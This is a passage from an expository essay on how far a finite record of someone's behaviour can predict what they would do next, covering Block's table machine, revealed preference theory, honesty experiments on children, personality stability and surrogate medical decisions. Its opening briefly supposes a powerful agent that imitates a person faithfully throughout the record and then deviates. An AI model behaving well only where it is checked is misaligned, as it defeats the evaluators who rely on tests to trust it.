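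Similarly, if a far more powerful agent were simulating the person, the shortest program might describe the agent. That could be worse, because the program's output after the record ends would depend on what the agent chose to do. The agent might imitate the person faithfully for every recorded second and then stop, much as quus stops matching plus at 57.

Other readers have worried that minds are fragile, so a model with a small error would behave bizarrely. Christiano answered that this fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a bad model would soon make a wrong prediction and we could discard it. His argument works for faults that affect everyday behaviour, such as a broken memory, but not for faults that appear only in circumstances the record doesn't cover.

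### Sensible answers from a stored table

So far the rival models have differed in what they would do next, but two systems can also give the same answers for different reasons. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed that her father was afraid of everybody, it might reply with "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" A few lines of this could look like the record of a real consultation, although the program understood nothing about fathers. A longer conversation would usually reveal the difference.

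The American philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine whose replies would not reveal that it was a machine. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which at least one participant is sensible. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the questioner replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth, and so on. To make the answers convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

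Nobody could build this machine. At 40 words a minute, an hour's typing is roughly 12,000 characters, and a keyboard with 30 keys can produce more than 10^17,000 strings of that length. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. But Block's argument requires only that the list be finite, and it is. His machine would respond sensibly to anything a questioner could type in the hour, yet he says it would have "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. This contradicts Dummett, who had written that a robot with the right behaviour has as good a claim to understand a language as a human speaker does, whatever is inside it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies to Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

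For anyone simulating a particular person, it matters where the table's entries come from. Block admits he has not shown that his machine could duplicate a real person's responses. He suggests that the programmers could work out exactly what Bertha would say from a psychological or physiological theory of her. Every answer to a question nobody ever asked Bertha would then come from that theory. Block also considers how the machine would handle a question about the latest events in the Middle East. The programmers could simulate someone who has heard no recent news, or they could keep updating the machine. But if Bertha had died before those events, each update would contain an opinion that the programmers had chosen for her.

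A much smaller table could match a finite record. It would need to store only the questions Bertha answered, with her answers, and it could reply "I'd rather not say" to everything else. It would score 100% on the record without predicting anything about her. Researchers can detect such a table by testing it on *held-out questions*, which the person has answered but whose answers the researchers withhold from the simulation until they score it.

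Held-out questions are an improvement, but they test a simulation only on the kinds of question they include. Suppose we give a simulation of Anna 2,000 of her 3,249 sums and hold out the other 1,249. A simulation that adds and one that quadds will both get every held-out sum right but disagree about 68 + 57. Similarly, a simulation of the columnist could be right about every strike he wrote about, including the ones its builders held out, and still be wrong about the nurses.

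## A shopper's purchases and the limits they set on the next one

A list of a shopper's past purchases can rule out many of the things she might buy next, if we assume she has stable preferences and acts on them. The economic theory of *revealed preference* rests on this assumption.

The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the theory of revealed preference in 1938. Economists at the time explained purchases by *utility*, roughly the satisfaction that goods give, which nobody can observe. Samuelson complained that even theories that claimed to do without utility showed "vestigial traces" of it. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Is the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference Falsifiable?*, he wanted to base the theory of demand on observed behaviour instead. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the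 first. She contradicts herself if, on another day, she buys the second when she could have afforded the first.

Hendrik Houthakker extended this rule in 1950 to chains of purchases, so that a shopper who prefers A to B and B to C should not choose C over A. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) points out that Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed an economist could observe what the shopper would buy at any prices and with any budget. That amounts to knowing all her dispositions as a shopper. In 1967 Sydney Afriat asked what follows from a finite list of purchases.

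Suppose a list gives the prices and the shopper's basket for each trip. Buying basket A shows that she likes it at least as much as any basket that would have cost no more that day. If such comparisons show, directly or through a chain, that she likes A at least as much as B, then A should not have been cheaper than B on the day she bought B, because otherwise she could have bought A and had money left over for more. *Afriat's theorem* is that a finite list meets this condition if and only if a single set of preferences, in which more is better, could have led to every purchase on it.

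The theorem also provides a way to find such preferences. We look for a number U for the utility of each basket, and a positive number λ for the value of an extra dollar on each trip, such that for any two trips s and t:

U(s) − U(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of basket s at trip t's prices − cost of basket t at trip t's prices)

Such numbers exist exactly when the list is consistent.

### Three trips to the market

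On a shopper's first trip, apples cost $1 a kilo and pears cost $2. She has $10 and buys 6 kilos of apples and 2 of pears, or (6, 2) for short. On her second trip, apples cost $2 and pears cost $1. She again has $10 and buys (2, 6).

These purchases are consistent. On the first trip (2, 6) would have cost 2 + 12 = $14, and on the second (6, 2) would have cost 12 + 2 = $14. On each trip she could not afford the basket she bought on the other, so neither purchase reveals a preference between the two. She would have been inconsistent if she had bought (2, 4) on the first trip and (4, 2) on the second, because each would have cost $10 when the other cost only $8.

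Passing this test is weak evidence that she has stable preferences. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) describes a common way to judge such tests by how often someone who spent her budget at random would fail. A random shopper would fail this test only if each purchase fell in the third of its budget line that was also affordable on the other trip. The chance of that is 1/9, so a random shopper would pass about 89% of the time.

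Now suppose that both fruits cost $1 and she has $8, so she will buy x kilos of apples and 8 − x of pears. Both her earlier baskets would cost exactly $8, so whatever she buys, she must like it at least as much as either of them. To be consistent, the new basket must therefore have cost at least $10 on each earlier trip:

First trip: x + 2(8 − x) ≥ 10, so x ≤ 6

Second trip: 2x + (8 − x) ≥ 10, so x ≥ 2

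She could physically buy anything from 0 to 8 kilos of apples, but to be consistent with her earlier purchases she must buy between 2 and 6. If she bought (7, 1), for example, she would be choosing it over (6, 2), but on the first trip she chose (6, 2) for $10 when (7, 1) would have cost $9.

*The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) turned this reasoning into a general forecasting method. We take every basket that would use up the shopper's new budget and discard those that would be inconsistent with her earlier purchases. We don't have to assume any particular formula for her utility.

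Without further assumptions, we cannot narrow the range. In Afriat's inequalities, we can set λ to 1 for both trips and let k be the utility of the second basket minus that of the first. The inequalities allow any k from −4 to 4. For each k, the first two purchases fit a shopper who values a kilos of apples and b kilos of pears at a + 2b or 2a + b + k, whichever is lower. On the third trip, this shopper buys 4 − k/2 kilos of apples. As k rises from −4 to 4, her purchase falls from 6 kilos to 2, so some shopper with the same record would make each purchase in the range.

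A small change in her budget can also remove these limits. If she had $7.99 to spend instead of $8, she could not afford either of her earlier baskets, so consistency would not rule out any purchase.

### A fruit that was never on sale before

Suppose that on the third trip the market sells mangoes for the first time, at $1 a kilo. The shopper spends her $8 on 7 kilos of apples, no pears and a kilo of mangoes. This would contradict her record only if she had earlier passed up the same basket, or a cheaper one that she likes as much, but she could never buy mangoes before. Any purchase that includes mangoes, from a single slice to $8 worth, is therefore consistent with her record. If she buys no mangoes, the old limits of 2 and 6 kilos of apples still apply.

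The shopper's purchases don't show how much she would spend on mangoes, because the market she visits doesn't sell them. After a thousand more trips there, we could know a great deal about how she trades apples against pears, but any amount she then spent on mangoes would still be consistent with her earlier purchases.

We can recover some of the old limits with a background assumption that economists call *weak separability*. Here it means that the amount of mangoes she has doesn't affect how she trades apples against pears. If she has $9 and spends $1 on mangoes, she has $8 left for the other fruit, and she should again buy between 2 and 6 kilos of apples. Demuynck and Hjertstrand remark that every empirical study of consumption relies on some assumption of this kind. The assumption seems reasonable for mangoes, but it would be risky if the new product were a pie crust that goes well only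 with apples. It also doesn't help us predict how much she will spend on mangoes.

A record can also omit something that she was buying. Crawford and De Rock report that Varian showed in 1988 that no list of purchases can fail the test if all the prices or all the quantities of one good are missing. Suppose the inconsistent shopper who bought (2, 4) and then (4, 2) also bought a jar of honey on the second trip, and honey had cost $3 on the first. Her second basket would have cost $8 + $3 = $11 on the first trip, which was more than she could afford then, so there is no contradiction. A man's letters may seem inconsistent for a similar reason if they never mention a debt that he was struggling to repay.

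### What more purchases reveal

More purchases of the same fruits can narrow the limits a lot. Suppose that on another trip apples cost $2 and pears cost $3, and the shopper spends $20 on 4 kilos of each. That basket would cost $8 on the day when both fruits cost $1, so whatever she buys that day must cost at least $20 at this trip's prices. This gives 2x + 3(8 − x) ≥ 20, so x ≤ 4. If she also buys 4 kilos of each for $20 when the prices are the other way round, the same reasoning gives x ≥ 4. She must then buy exactly 4 kilos of apples. If someone's choices are consistent, a finite record of them can therefore entail what she would do in a situation she has never faced.

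Real purchase records rarely set tight limits on what a shopper will buy next. In *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses*, Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2008) tightened these limits by estimating how purchases at each set of past prices vary with income. We can then compare the new budget with what a shopper would have bought at earlier prices with a little more or less money. But these estimates pool data from many households, so some of the extra precision comes from assuming that the shopper resembles other people in the data.

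As the shopper's purchases multiply, any preferences that fit them all get closer and closer to her true ones, provided the observations are rich enough. This comes from Mas-Colell (1978), *On revealed preference analysis*, as summarised in Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*. The result also requires a technical boundary condition and a limit on how sharply her purchases can change when her income changes slightly.

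Chambers and colleagues prove a similar result for choices between two options at a time. An experimenter, Alice, offers a subject, Bob, one pair after another, and her estimate of his preferences approaches the truth under three main conditions. Two of them are that her options eventually come as close as we like to every possible option, and that she eventually offers every pair of the options she uses. The first of these fails if a market never sells mangoes, because a whole region of possible baskets is then never offered.

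They also require Bob's preferences to be *locally strict*. Whenever he likes one option at least as much as another, he must strictly prefer some option very close to the first over some option very close to the second. Without this condition, he might be indifferent across a range of options, and because he has to pick one of each pair, his picks could look like preferences.

The remaining condition is that the set of preferences Alice considers possible must be *closed*, meaning that if preferences in the set approach a limit, that limit is in the set too. Suppose Bob always prefers more money, and Alice offers him various amounts up to a dollar but never nothing. His choices fit the hypothesis that he prefers more to less. They also fit a rival hypothesis, that he likes getting nothing as much as getting a dollar, likes amounts less and less as they rise from zero to some tiny sum, and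 prefers more after that. However small the amounts Alice has offered, some such rival differs from the first hypothesis only in how Bob ranks smaller amounts, much as quus differs from plus only beyond the sums Anna has recorded. Alice can avoid this problem only by excluding such rivals from the start, so she would need background assumptions even with unlimited data.

Bob may also make mistakes. If he is always more likely to choose what he prefers, Alice can pick the preferences that require the fewest mistakes to explain his choices, and her estimate will still approach the truth as she observes more of them. When the possible preferences are not too varied, Chambers and colleagues also bound the number of choices she needs. Bob's choices agree with his true preferences more often than with any alternative that differs from them by a given amount, and the smallest such difference in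 frequency is r. The bound is proportional to 1/r², so halving r quadruples it. A person makes a finite number of choices in her life, and her preferences may change before she has made enough of them.

### When we don't know how well she chooses

The limits on the shopper's apples depend heavily on assuming that she is consistent. Afriat measured inconsistency by how much of her budget a shopper seems to waste. The shopper who bought (2, 4) and then (4, 2) spent $10 each time when the other basket cost $8, so she wasted 20%. If we let the original shopper waste even 1%, the limits of 2 and 6 kilos disappear. Spending $8 would then reveal a preference only over baskets that cost up to $7.92, and her earlier baskets cost $8.

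Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, entirely drop the assumption that people choose well. They divide a person into a *reward function*, which specifies how much she values each act in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases. They suppose that an observer already knows what she would do in every situation, which is far more than any biography contains. Even so, her behaviour fits every possible reward function, because for each one some planner would produce that behaviour.

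The same purchases even fit opposite preferences. The shopper may have bought (6, 2) because she liked it best of everything she could afford, or because she liked it least and always chooses what she likes least. If we reverse both her values and her way of choosing, her purchases stay the same.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't help, because describing the reversed shopper takes little more than two extra minus signs. Some other bad explanations are simpler still. In one, she values nothing and just happens to behave as she does. In another, she values doing exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake. These need little more than a description of her behaviour, which any explanation has to contain in some form. A realistic account would also have to describe her biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social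 security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. They prove that the bad explanations are close to the simplest possible, given a reasonable programming language. They argue at length that the realistic one is not, but this is only a conjecture.

Surely nobody always chooses what she likes least, but we don't learn this from a shopper's behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs *normative assumptions*, and they think people must share some, because we often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Even the weak assumption that Bob is more likely than not to choose what he prefers excludes the reversed shopper. But it gives the wrong answer about a smoker who wants to give up and still accepts nine cigarettes out of ten. We could ask him what he wants, but then we have to assume that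 his answer is a better guide than his smoking, and people sometimes make up a preference when asked for one.

Opposite explanations that fit all of a shopper's dispositions predict the same purchases, so someone who only wants a simulation to buy what she would have bought can use either. The choice matters if her family wants to use the simulation to spend her money as she would have wanted, because one explanation implies that they should buy the baskets she always bought and the other that they should buy almost anything else.

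## Schoolchildren tested for honesty in many situations

In the 1920s two American psychologists, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, measured how consistent schoolchildren's honesty was. They directed the Character Education Inquiry, a five-year project at Teachers College, Columbia University, and reported the results in *Studies in Deceit*, the first part of *Studies in the nature of character* (1928). They gave about 11,000 children, mostly aged 8 to 16, chances to cheat, lie and steal in classrooms, at parties, in athletic contests and at home.

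The children usually thought that nobody could catch them. In one test, the researchers collected the pupils' answers, secretly copied them, and handed the papers back with an answer key for the pupils to mark their own work. Any answer that differed from the copy showed that the pupil had cheated. In another, the children had to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, and a very high score showed that a child had peeped. To test for stealing, the researchers handed out boxes of puzzles, each containing a dime, and checked which boxes came back without it. To test for lying, they later asked the children whether they had cheated.

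Supervision made a difference too. Time's *Cheater Children* reports a talk by May about 245 pupils at a Manhattan school. While teachers watched closely, 3% of them cheated, but pupils passed notes when the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention. A record of only closely watched examinations would make almost all of these children look honest.

Children who cheated on one kind of test were only slightly more likely to cheat, lie or steal on another. The correlation between two different tests was a little over 0.2 on average, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half the children cheated on each of two tests, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that 60% of those who cheated on the first also cheated on the second, compared with 40% of those who didn't cheat on the first.

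Children were much more consistent when the same temptation came up again. The psychologists Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett later pointed out that, in these data, copying from an answer key on one test correlated at about 0.8 with copying from a key on a similar test months later. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was a collection of habits tied to particular situations rather than a single trait.

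Other researchers thought this went too far. In *General and Specific Factors in Character*, Julius Maller, who had worked on the Inquiry, looked for a common factor behind its measures of character. He used a statistical method devised by the psychologist Charles Spearman. If a single factor explains all the correlations among four tests, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their correlations with the factor. So the correlation between tests 1 and 2 multiplied by the correlation between tests 3 and 4 should equal the correlation between tests 1 and 3 multiplied by the correlation between tests 2 and 4. Maller found signs of such a factor, which he took to be a readiness to give up a small gain now for a larger one later.

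In 1963 Roger Burton reanalysed the honesty tests, leaving out the least reliable ones, and found a general factor that accounted for somewhat more than a third of the variation in the rest. This challenges Hartshorne and May less than it seems to, because we should expect a general factor of about this size even from weak correlations. If k tests all correlate at r, their largest common factor accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variation. For six tests that correlate at 0.2, that is a third. Burton thought that children differ in general honesty but do not divide into the honest and the dishonest.

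### Doubts about character

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the American psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed studies of many traits and found that questionnaire scores rarely correlated with behaviour above about 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in behaviour (0.3² = 0.09), so Mischel thought that psychologists who described people by broad traits were claiming to know far more than they did.

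Three decades later, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used evidence of this kind against theories of virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* sets out their argument. If most people had traditional virtues and vices as general traits, well-designed experiments would find most people behaving accordingly. Experiments do not find this, so most people do not have such traits.

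Harman and Doris drew different conclusions from it. According to *Possibility of Virtue*, Harman held that such traits do not exist, while Doris objected that they do little to predict or explain behaviour. In *Character and Consistency*, Doris calls trait-based predictions and explanations "very often empirically inadequate", because people's behaviour is so sensitive to their situation. The review of *Lack of Character* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews stresses that he thinks robust traits are rare rather than nonexistent. He also accepts much narrower traits. For example, a man might be reliably brave when sailing in rough weather with friends, but this would tell us little about how he would behave in a burning house.

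The honesty tests support Doris's view better than Harman's. A correlation of 0.2 is weak, but it would be 0 if children did not differ in general honesty. The correlation of 0.8 for copying from a key also shows how reliable a narrow trait can be.

The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan objected that such tests can count a child as inconsistent when the child is following a sensible rule. A boy who takes coins from an empty classroom may believe that finders are keepers, and a girl who lies to keep a friend out of trouble may think that loyalty matters more than honesty. Neither has broken a standard that he or she accepts. In *Character, consistency, and classification*, Webber (2006) thinks that Sreenivasan and Doris were partly talking past each other, because both wrote about "cross-situational consistency" without defining it. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews similarly complains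 that Doris never explains satisfactorily what counts as a situation. The definition affects the results, because the children look fairly consistent if we treat every unsupervised examination as one situation, but not if we group examinations with party games and stray dimes.

Sreenivasan's point weakens the case against virtue, but it does little to help a biographer. Someone who knows only which tests a girl cheated on does not know what she thought about loyalty, so the record is an equally poor guide to her next act whether or not she had good reasons.

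### What an average can predict

The most influential reply to Mischel came from Seymour Epstein in 1979. He pointed out that a single act is a poor measure of a person, just as a single question is a poor measure of how well someone knows French. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* summarises his finding that, for several kinds of response, measurements become more reliable as we average them over more occasions. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate* explains that someone is sometimes shyer than usual and sometimes less shy, and that these differences tend to cancel out over many occasions.

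Simple algebra shows how much averaging can help. Each act gets a score for honesty, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across children. The correlation between two acts then equals their *covariance*, the average product of their scores. We assume that every pair of acts has the same correlation, r.

Now average n acts for each child. To find the variance of this average, we add up n variances of 1 and n(n − 1) covariances of r, and divide by n²:

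variance of the average = (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

With 20 acts and r = 0.2, this is 4.8/20 = 0.24.

The *reliability* of the average is its correlation with the average of n other acts by the same children. Every act in one set has a covariance of r with every act in the other, so the two averages also have a covariance of r. To turn this into a correlation, we divide by the variance of the average:

reliability = nr/(1 + (n − 1)r)

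For 20 acts, this is 4/4.8, or about 0.83. So Epstein was right that single acts can correlate weakly even when their average is very stable.

To predict one new act, we again start from a covariance of r. But the new act is not an average, so its standard deviation is 1, while that of the average is the square root of its variance:

correlation with one new act = r/√((1 + (n − 1)r)/n) = √r × √reliability

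For 20 acts, the correlation with a new act is 0.2/√0.24, or about 0.41. With 200 acts, the reliability rises to 0.98, but the correlation reaches only 0.44. Reliability cannot exceed 1, so no number of acts can raise the correlation above √0.2, or about 0.45.

Suppose that half the children cheat in each situation. The variance of a yes-or-no act is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and two acts with a correlation of 0.2 have a covariance of 0.05. If children differ only in how often they cheat, 0.05 is also the variance of their long-run rates of cheating, so the standard deviation of those rates is about 22 percentage points. A child one standard deviation above the average cheats in about 72% of situations. If we know this rate exactly and always predict that she will cheat, we will be wrong about 28% of the time. For a child whose rate is 50%, we will be wrong half the time even if we know the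 rate.

We can compare this with predicting from the *base rate* alone, which is how common an act is in the population. Here the base rate is 50%, so someone who knows nothing about the individual children will be right half the time. If the children's rates form a smooth hump between 0 and 100% with the variance above (a Beta(2, 2) distribution), someone who knows every child's exact rate will be right about 69% of the time, which is a big improvement but still leaves nearly a third of the predictions wrong.

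These limits matter less if we mainly want to know how someone usually behaves. W. W. Norton gives the example of choosing a roommate or an employee. A landlord who wants a quiet tenant can put up with a few loud evenings. But a bank manager who wonders whether a clerk took money from a drawer on Tuesday should not rely on the clerk's average honesty.

The calculation also assumes that the 20 acts come from 20 different kinds of situation. Suppose instead that they are all chances to copy from an answer key, and that they correlate with each other at 0.8. Their average has a variance of (1 + 19 × 0.8)/20 = 0.81, so its standard deviation is 0.9. If each act still correlates at 0.2 with taking a dime, the average correlates with taking a dime at 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, so 20 examinations predict it barely better than one. A biographer who has thousands of a politician's speeches but no record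 of his private life would have much the same difficulty predicting how he behaves in private.

A stable average may also reflect character less than it seems to. A student who talks a lot every week may be talkative by nature, or she may talk a lot because she spends every week in the same seminars with the same friends. Her record at home fits both explanations, so it doesn't settle whether she would talk as much if she moved abroad.

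### If this situation, then that behaviour

Averaging someone's behaviour means treating all variation around the mean as noise, but some of it may be a regular part of their character. Mischel himself came to think so. In 1994 he, Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright published a study of 84 children at a summer camp for children with behavioural problems. Over six weeks, observers recorded each child's behaviour for an average of 167 hours, noting how the child reacted to five kinds of situation: a friendly approach from another child, teasing or provocation by another child, and praise, a warning or punishment from an adult.

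Most children are more aggressive when teased than when praised. The researchers removed this effect by comparing each child with the average for each situation. They divided each child's encounters into two sets and checked whether the child had the same profile of high and low scores in both. The average correlation between the two profiles was about 0.47 for verbal aggression and closer to 0.2 for some other behaviours. Two children could therefore be equally aggressive overall, even if one regularly lashed out at other children who teased him and the other at adults who warned her.

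This is good evidence that such patterns exist, at least for verbal aggression. But 0.47 is far from perfect, and each profile had only five points. The children were at the camp because their behaviour had caused trouble, so other children may have weaker patterns.

In work published in 2001, William Fleeson asked students to report several times a day, over two or three weeks, how they had just been behaving, such as how talkative or hard-working they had been. A typical student's behaviour ranged over most of the scale and varied about as much as students differed from one another, or more. Yet students' averages in one part of the study correlated very strongly with their averages in another. Fleeson proposed treating a trait as a whole distribution of behaviour rather than a single level.

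His findings fit the algebra above. If acts correlate at 0.2, differences between people's averages account for only 20% of the variation, and the other 80% is within each person. The findings also imply that a simulated introvert who is quiet at every party is inaccurate, because a real introvert is sometimes the loudest person in the room.

Patterns of the form "if this situation, then that behaviour" help us predict what a person will do in situations the record covers, but much less in others. Suppose a girl at the camp insults children who tease her but stays calm when adults warn her. She may get angry at anyone who mocks her, or only at people who cannot punish her. If an adult mocks her, the first rule predicts an insult and the second predicts silence. Both rules fit everything the observers saw, much as two views about strikes fit everything the newspaper columnist wrote.

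To extend the pattern, we have to decide which recorded situation the new one most resembles *for her*. We might guess from how other children react, or ask her what she minds about being teased, but her recorded behaviour does not show which similarities matter to her.

Most of Hartshorne and May's tests could not show whether a child would cheat to repay a favour, because a child who cheated on them usually did so for his or her own benefit. *Children Cheat to Return a Favor* examined this in children aged 5 to 8. In a guessing game, the children were more inclined to cheat for someone who had shared something valuable with them than for someone who hadn't. In a dice game, the evidence moderately favoured no such difference. Even a record of a child cheating to repay a favour would therefore leave it unclear in which other games the child would do so.

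The children's principles would also have been a poor guide to their conduct. When the researchers asked about other people, children of the same ages condemned cheating even if the cheater was helping someone else. Hartshorne and May had also tested children's moral knowledge separately from their conduct, in *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*. A firm statement about honesty in a diary gives a biographer good evidence of what the diarist believed, but weaker evidence of what the diarist would have done for a friend.

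### How a record ages

So far we have assumed that the person stays the same, but people may change over the sixty years a biography can cover. Asendorpf (1992) explains in *Beyond Stability* how to separate real change from measurement error. If people take the same personality test twice within a few weeks, their scores will differ a little even though their personalities have hardly changed. If scores taken several years apart correlate less than scores taken a few weeks apart, and the test is a good measure of the trait, people have probably changed relative to one another.

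In 2019 Rodica Damian and colleagues published a study of 1,795 Americans who filled in personality questionnaires in high school and again 50 years later. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.23, or 0.31 after the researchers corrected for measurement error. Scores also moved by about half a standard deviation on average, mostly towards greater maturity.

If honesty lasts about as well as these traits, even a perfect measure of someone's honesty at 16 would correlate only about 0.14 (0.31 × 0.45) with a single honest or dishonest act at 66. This assumes that honesty at 16 affects the later act only through honesty at 66. Correcting for the common trend would not raise that figure, because adding the same amount to everyone's score doesn't change the differences between people. The correction would make predictions of a person's later honesty more accurate on average,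 but its size comes from studies of other people.

Records from adulthood go out of date more slowly. In a 2022 review, Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues combined studies of more than 178,000 people to measure how well people keep their rank on a trait. The stability of these ranks rose through childhood and adolescence and levelled off at around 25. An influential review from 2000 had found that stability kept rising well into middle age, but the newer data showed little sign of this.

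Orwell was 46 when he died, so his temperament would probably have changed less by 1965 than a schoolboy's would over fifteen years. These reviews mostly cover broad traits such as conscientiousness and emotional stability, which can stay the same while someone's politics change completely. Estimating how far Orwell's opinion of American power might have shifted requires evidence about how political opinions change.

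## Relatives asked what an incapacitated patient would want

The honesty tests sampled a few hours of each child's behaviour, whereas a husband or a daughter may have watched someone for forty years. Hospitals depend on that knowledge when a patient can no longer make decisions. Most American states direct doctors to a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, who has to make the choice the patient would have made, a standard ethicists call *substituted judgment*.

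*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Doctors revived her, but lack of oxygen had severely damaged her brain. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on artificial feeding. Her husband and her parents strongly disagreed about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

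Few healthy 26-year-olds have discussed artificial feeding with anyone. S could have written an *advance directive*, which sets out the treatments someone would accept after losing the ability to decide, but most people never write one. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, these directives often fail to cover the situation that arises.

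In substituted judgment, *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances, had she been able to, from the moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. S's case is finkish, because the injury that raises the question also destroyed her ability to answer it. Her surrogates therefore have to ask what she would have said the day before the injury if someone had described her future to her.

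### How often relatives are right

An incapacitated patient can't say whether a relative's prediction is right, so researchers study patients who can still answer. They describe an imaginary illness, ask patients which treatments they would want, and separately ask each patient's surrogate, the person who would decide for them, to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of this kind, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. In one scenario, patients imagined that a stroke had left them in a coma for months, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake, and said whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped. Across all the studies, surrogates predicted about 68% of the answers correctly.

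Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than relatives whom the law would have assigned. Surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who had not. In a randomised trial of 401 older patients, published by Peter Ditto and colleagues in 2001, surrogates were no more accurate even when they had read the patient's advance directive or discussed it with the patient. Several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

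Some surrogates seem to consider what would be best for the patient rather than what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mostly white and educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. A daughter may choose what she thinks is best for her father and sincerely believe that he would have chosen it too. The same paper cites a review in which relatives were more accurate when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgment, which means choosing as the patient would. The paper's own study concerned life stories, the closest thing to a biography in this research, and it concludes that they are inadequate for predicting people's end-of-life wishes.

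A score of 68% beats the 50% expected from tossing a coin on yes-or-no questions, but the base rate is a harder standard to beat. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler's 2007 paper *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* tested a rule that uses no information about the individual patient except the medical situation. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that otherwise they don't. In the same scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. The researchers suspect that both scores were well above 68% because these scenarios were easier than the rest.

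Despite the tie, the relatives may have known something about the patients as individuals. Suppose that 75 patients out of 100 would refuse a treatment and 25 would want it. A rule that always predicts refusal is right about the 75 and wrong about the other 25. Relatives might also be right about 75 patients, but these could be 63 who would refuse and 12 who would want the treatment. They would then have recognised nearly half of the patients with the less common wish, all of whom the rule misses. A patient with unusual wishes would therefore have good reason to prefer a relative, even though the two methods are equally accurate on average.

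### When patients change their own answers

Relatives cannot reliably predict a patient's answer if the patient would not give the same answer consistently. In a 2014 review, Catherine Auriemma and colleagues found that in most studies, most patients kept the same preferences over time, and that seriously ill patients were generally more consistent than healthier older people. The reviewers could not give one overall figure because the studies defined stability in different ways and measured it over different intervals.

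To see how much wavering would matter, suppose each patient has a usual answer to each question and gives it 80% of the time. If answers on two occasions are independent, they will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A surrogate who scored 68% would predict a patient's answer as well as the patient's own earlier answer does. A surrogate who knew every usual answer would score 80%.

Patients are probably steadier than that. If they give their usual answer 90% of the time, they agree with themselves 82% of the time when asked twice, and a surrogate who always knew their usual answer would score 90%. To score 68%, surrogates would have to know the usual answer about 72.5% of the time (0.725 × 0.9 + 0.275 × 0.1 = 0.68). Of their 32 percentage points of error, 10 would remain however well they knew the patient, and the other 22 would come from not knowing the usual answer. Researchers could check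 this kind of split by questioning patients twice and seeing whether surrogates make more mistakes where patients change their answers.

Patients can also give stable answers without having had a view before they were first asked. A woman who has never thought about ventilators may form an opinion during the first interview, remember it, and repeat it at the second. Her husband could not have known her opinion before the first interview, because she did not have one yet.

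### Opinions about a law that did not exist

In 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues reported a survey that asked people whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which the researchers had invented, should be repealed. A third of the respondents gave a firm opinion, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a University of Cincinnati notice about a magazine article that describes the survey. Bishop called such answers "pseudo-opinions". Far fewer people gave one if the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion at all, and even without that question most respondents did not take a side.

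Pseudo-opinions can be predictable. In 1995 The Washington Post asked about the same imaginary Act, telling some people that President Clinton wanted to repeal it and others that the Republicans in Congress did. People's answers tended to follow their party. Someone who knew a respondent's party could therefore have made a fair guess at the answer, even though the respondent had no opinion on the Act before the interview. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* describes a similar effect with a real law, the USA Patriot Act. Most people knew little about it, so they looked for clues in the question, and small changes in wording greatly altered the opinions they reported.

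Philip Converse had raised the problem in 1964, using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people's answers changed almost at random. Answers four years apart correlated about as strongly as answers two years apart. If people had been steadily changing their minds, the correlation should have been lower over four years. For example, a two-year correlation of 0.3 would have fallen to about 0.09 (0.3²). Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions on the issue and that the others had no real opinion.

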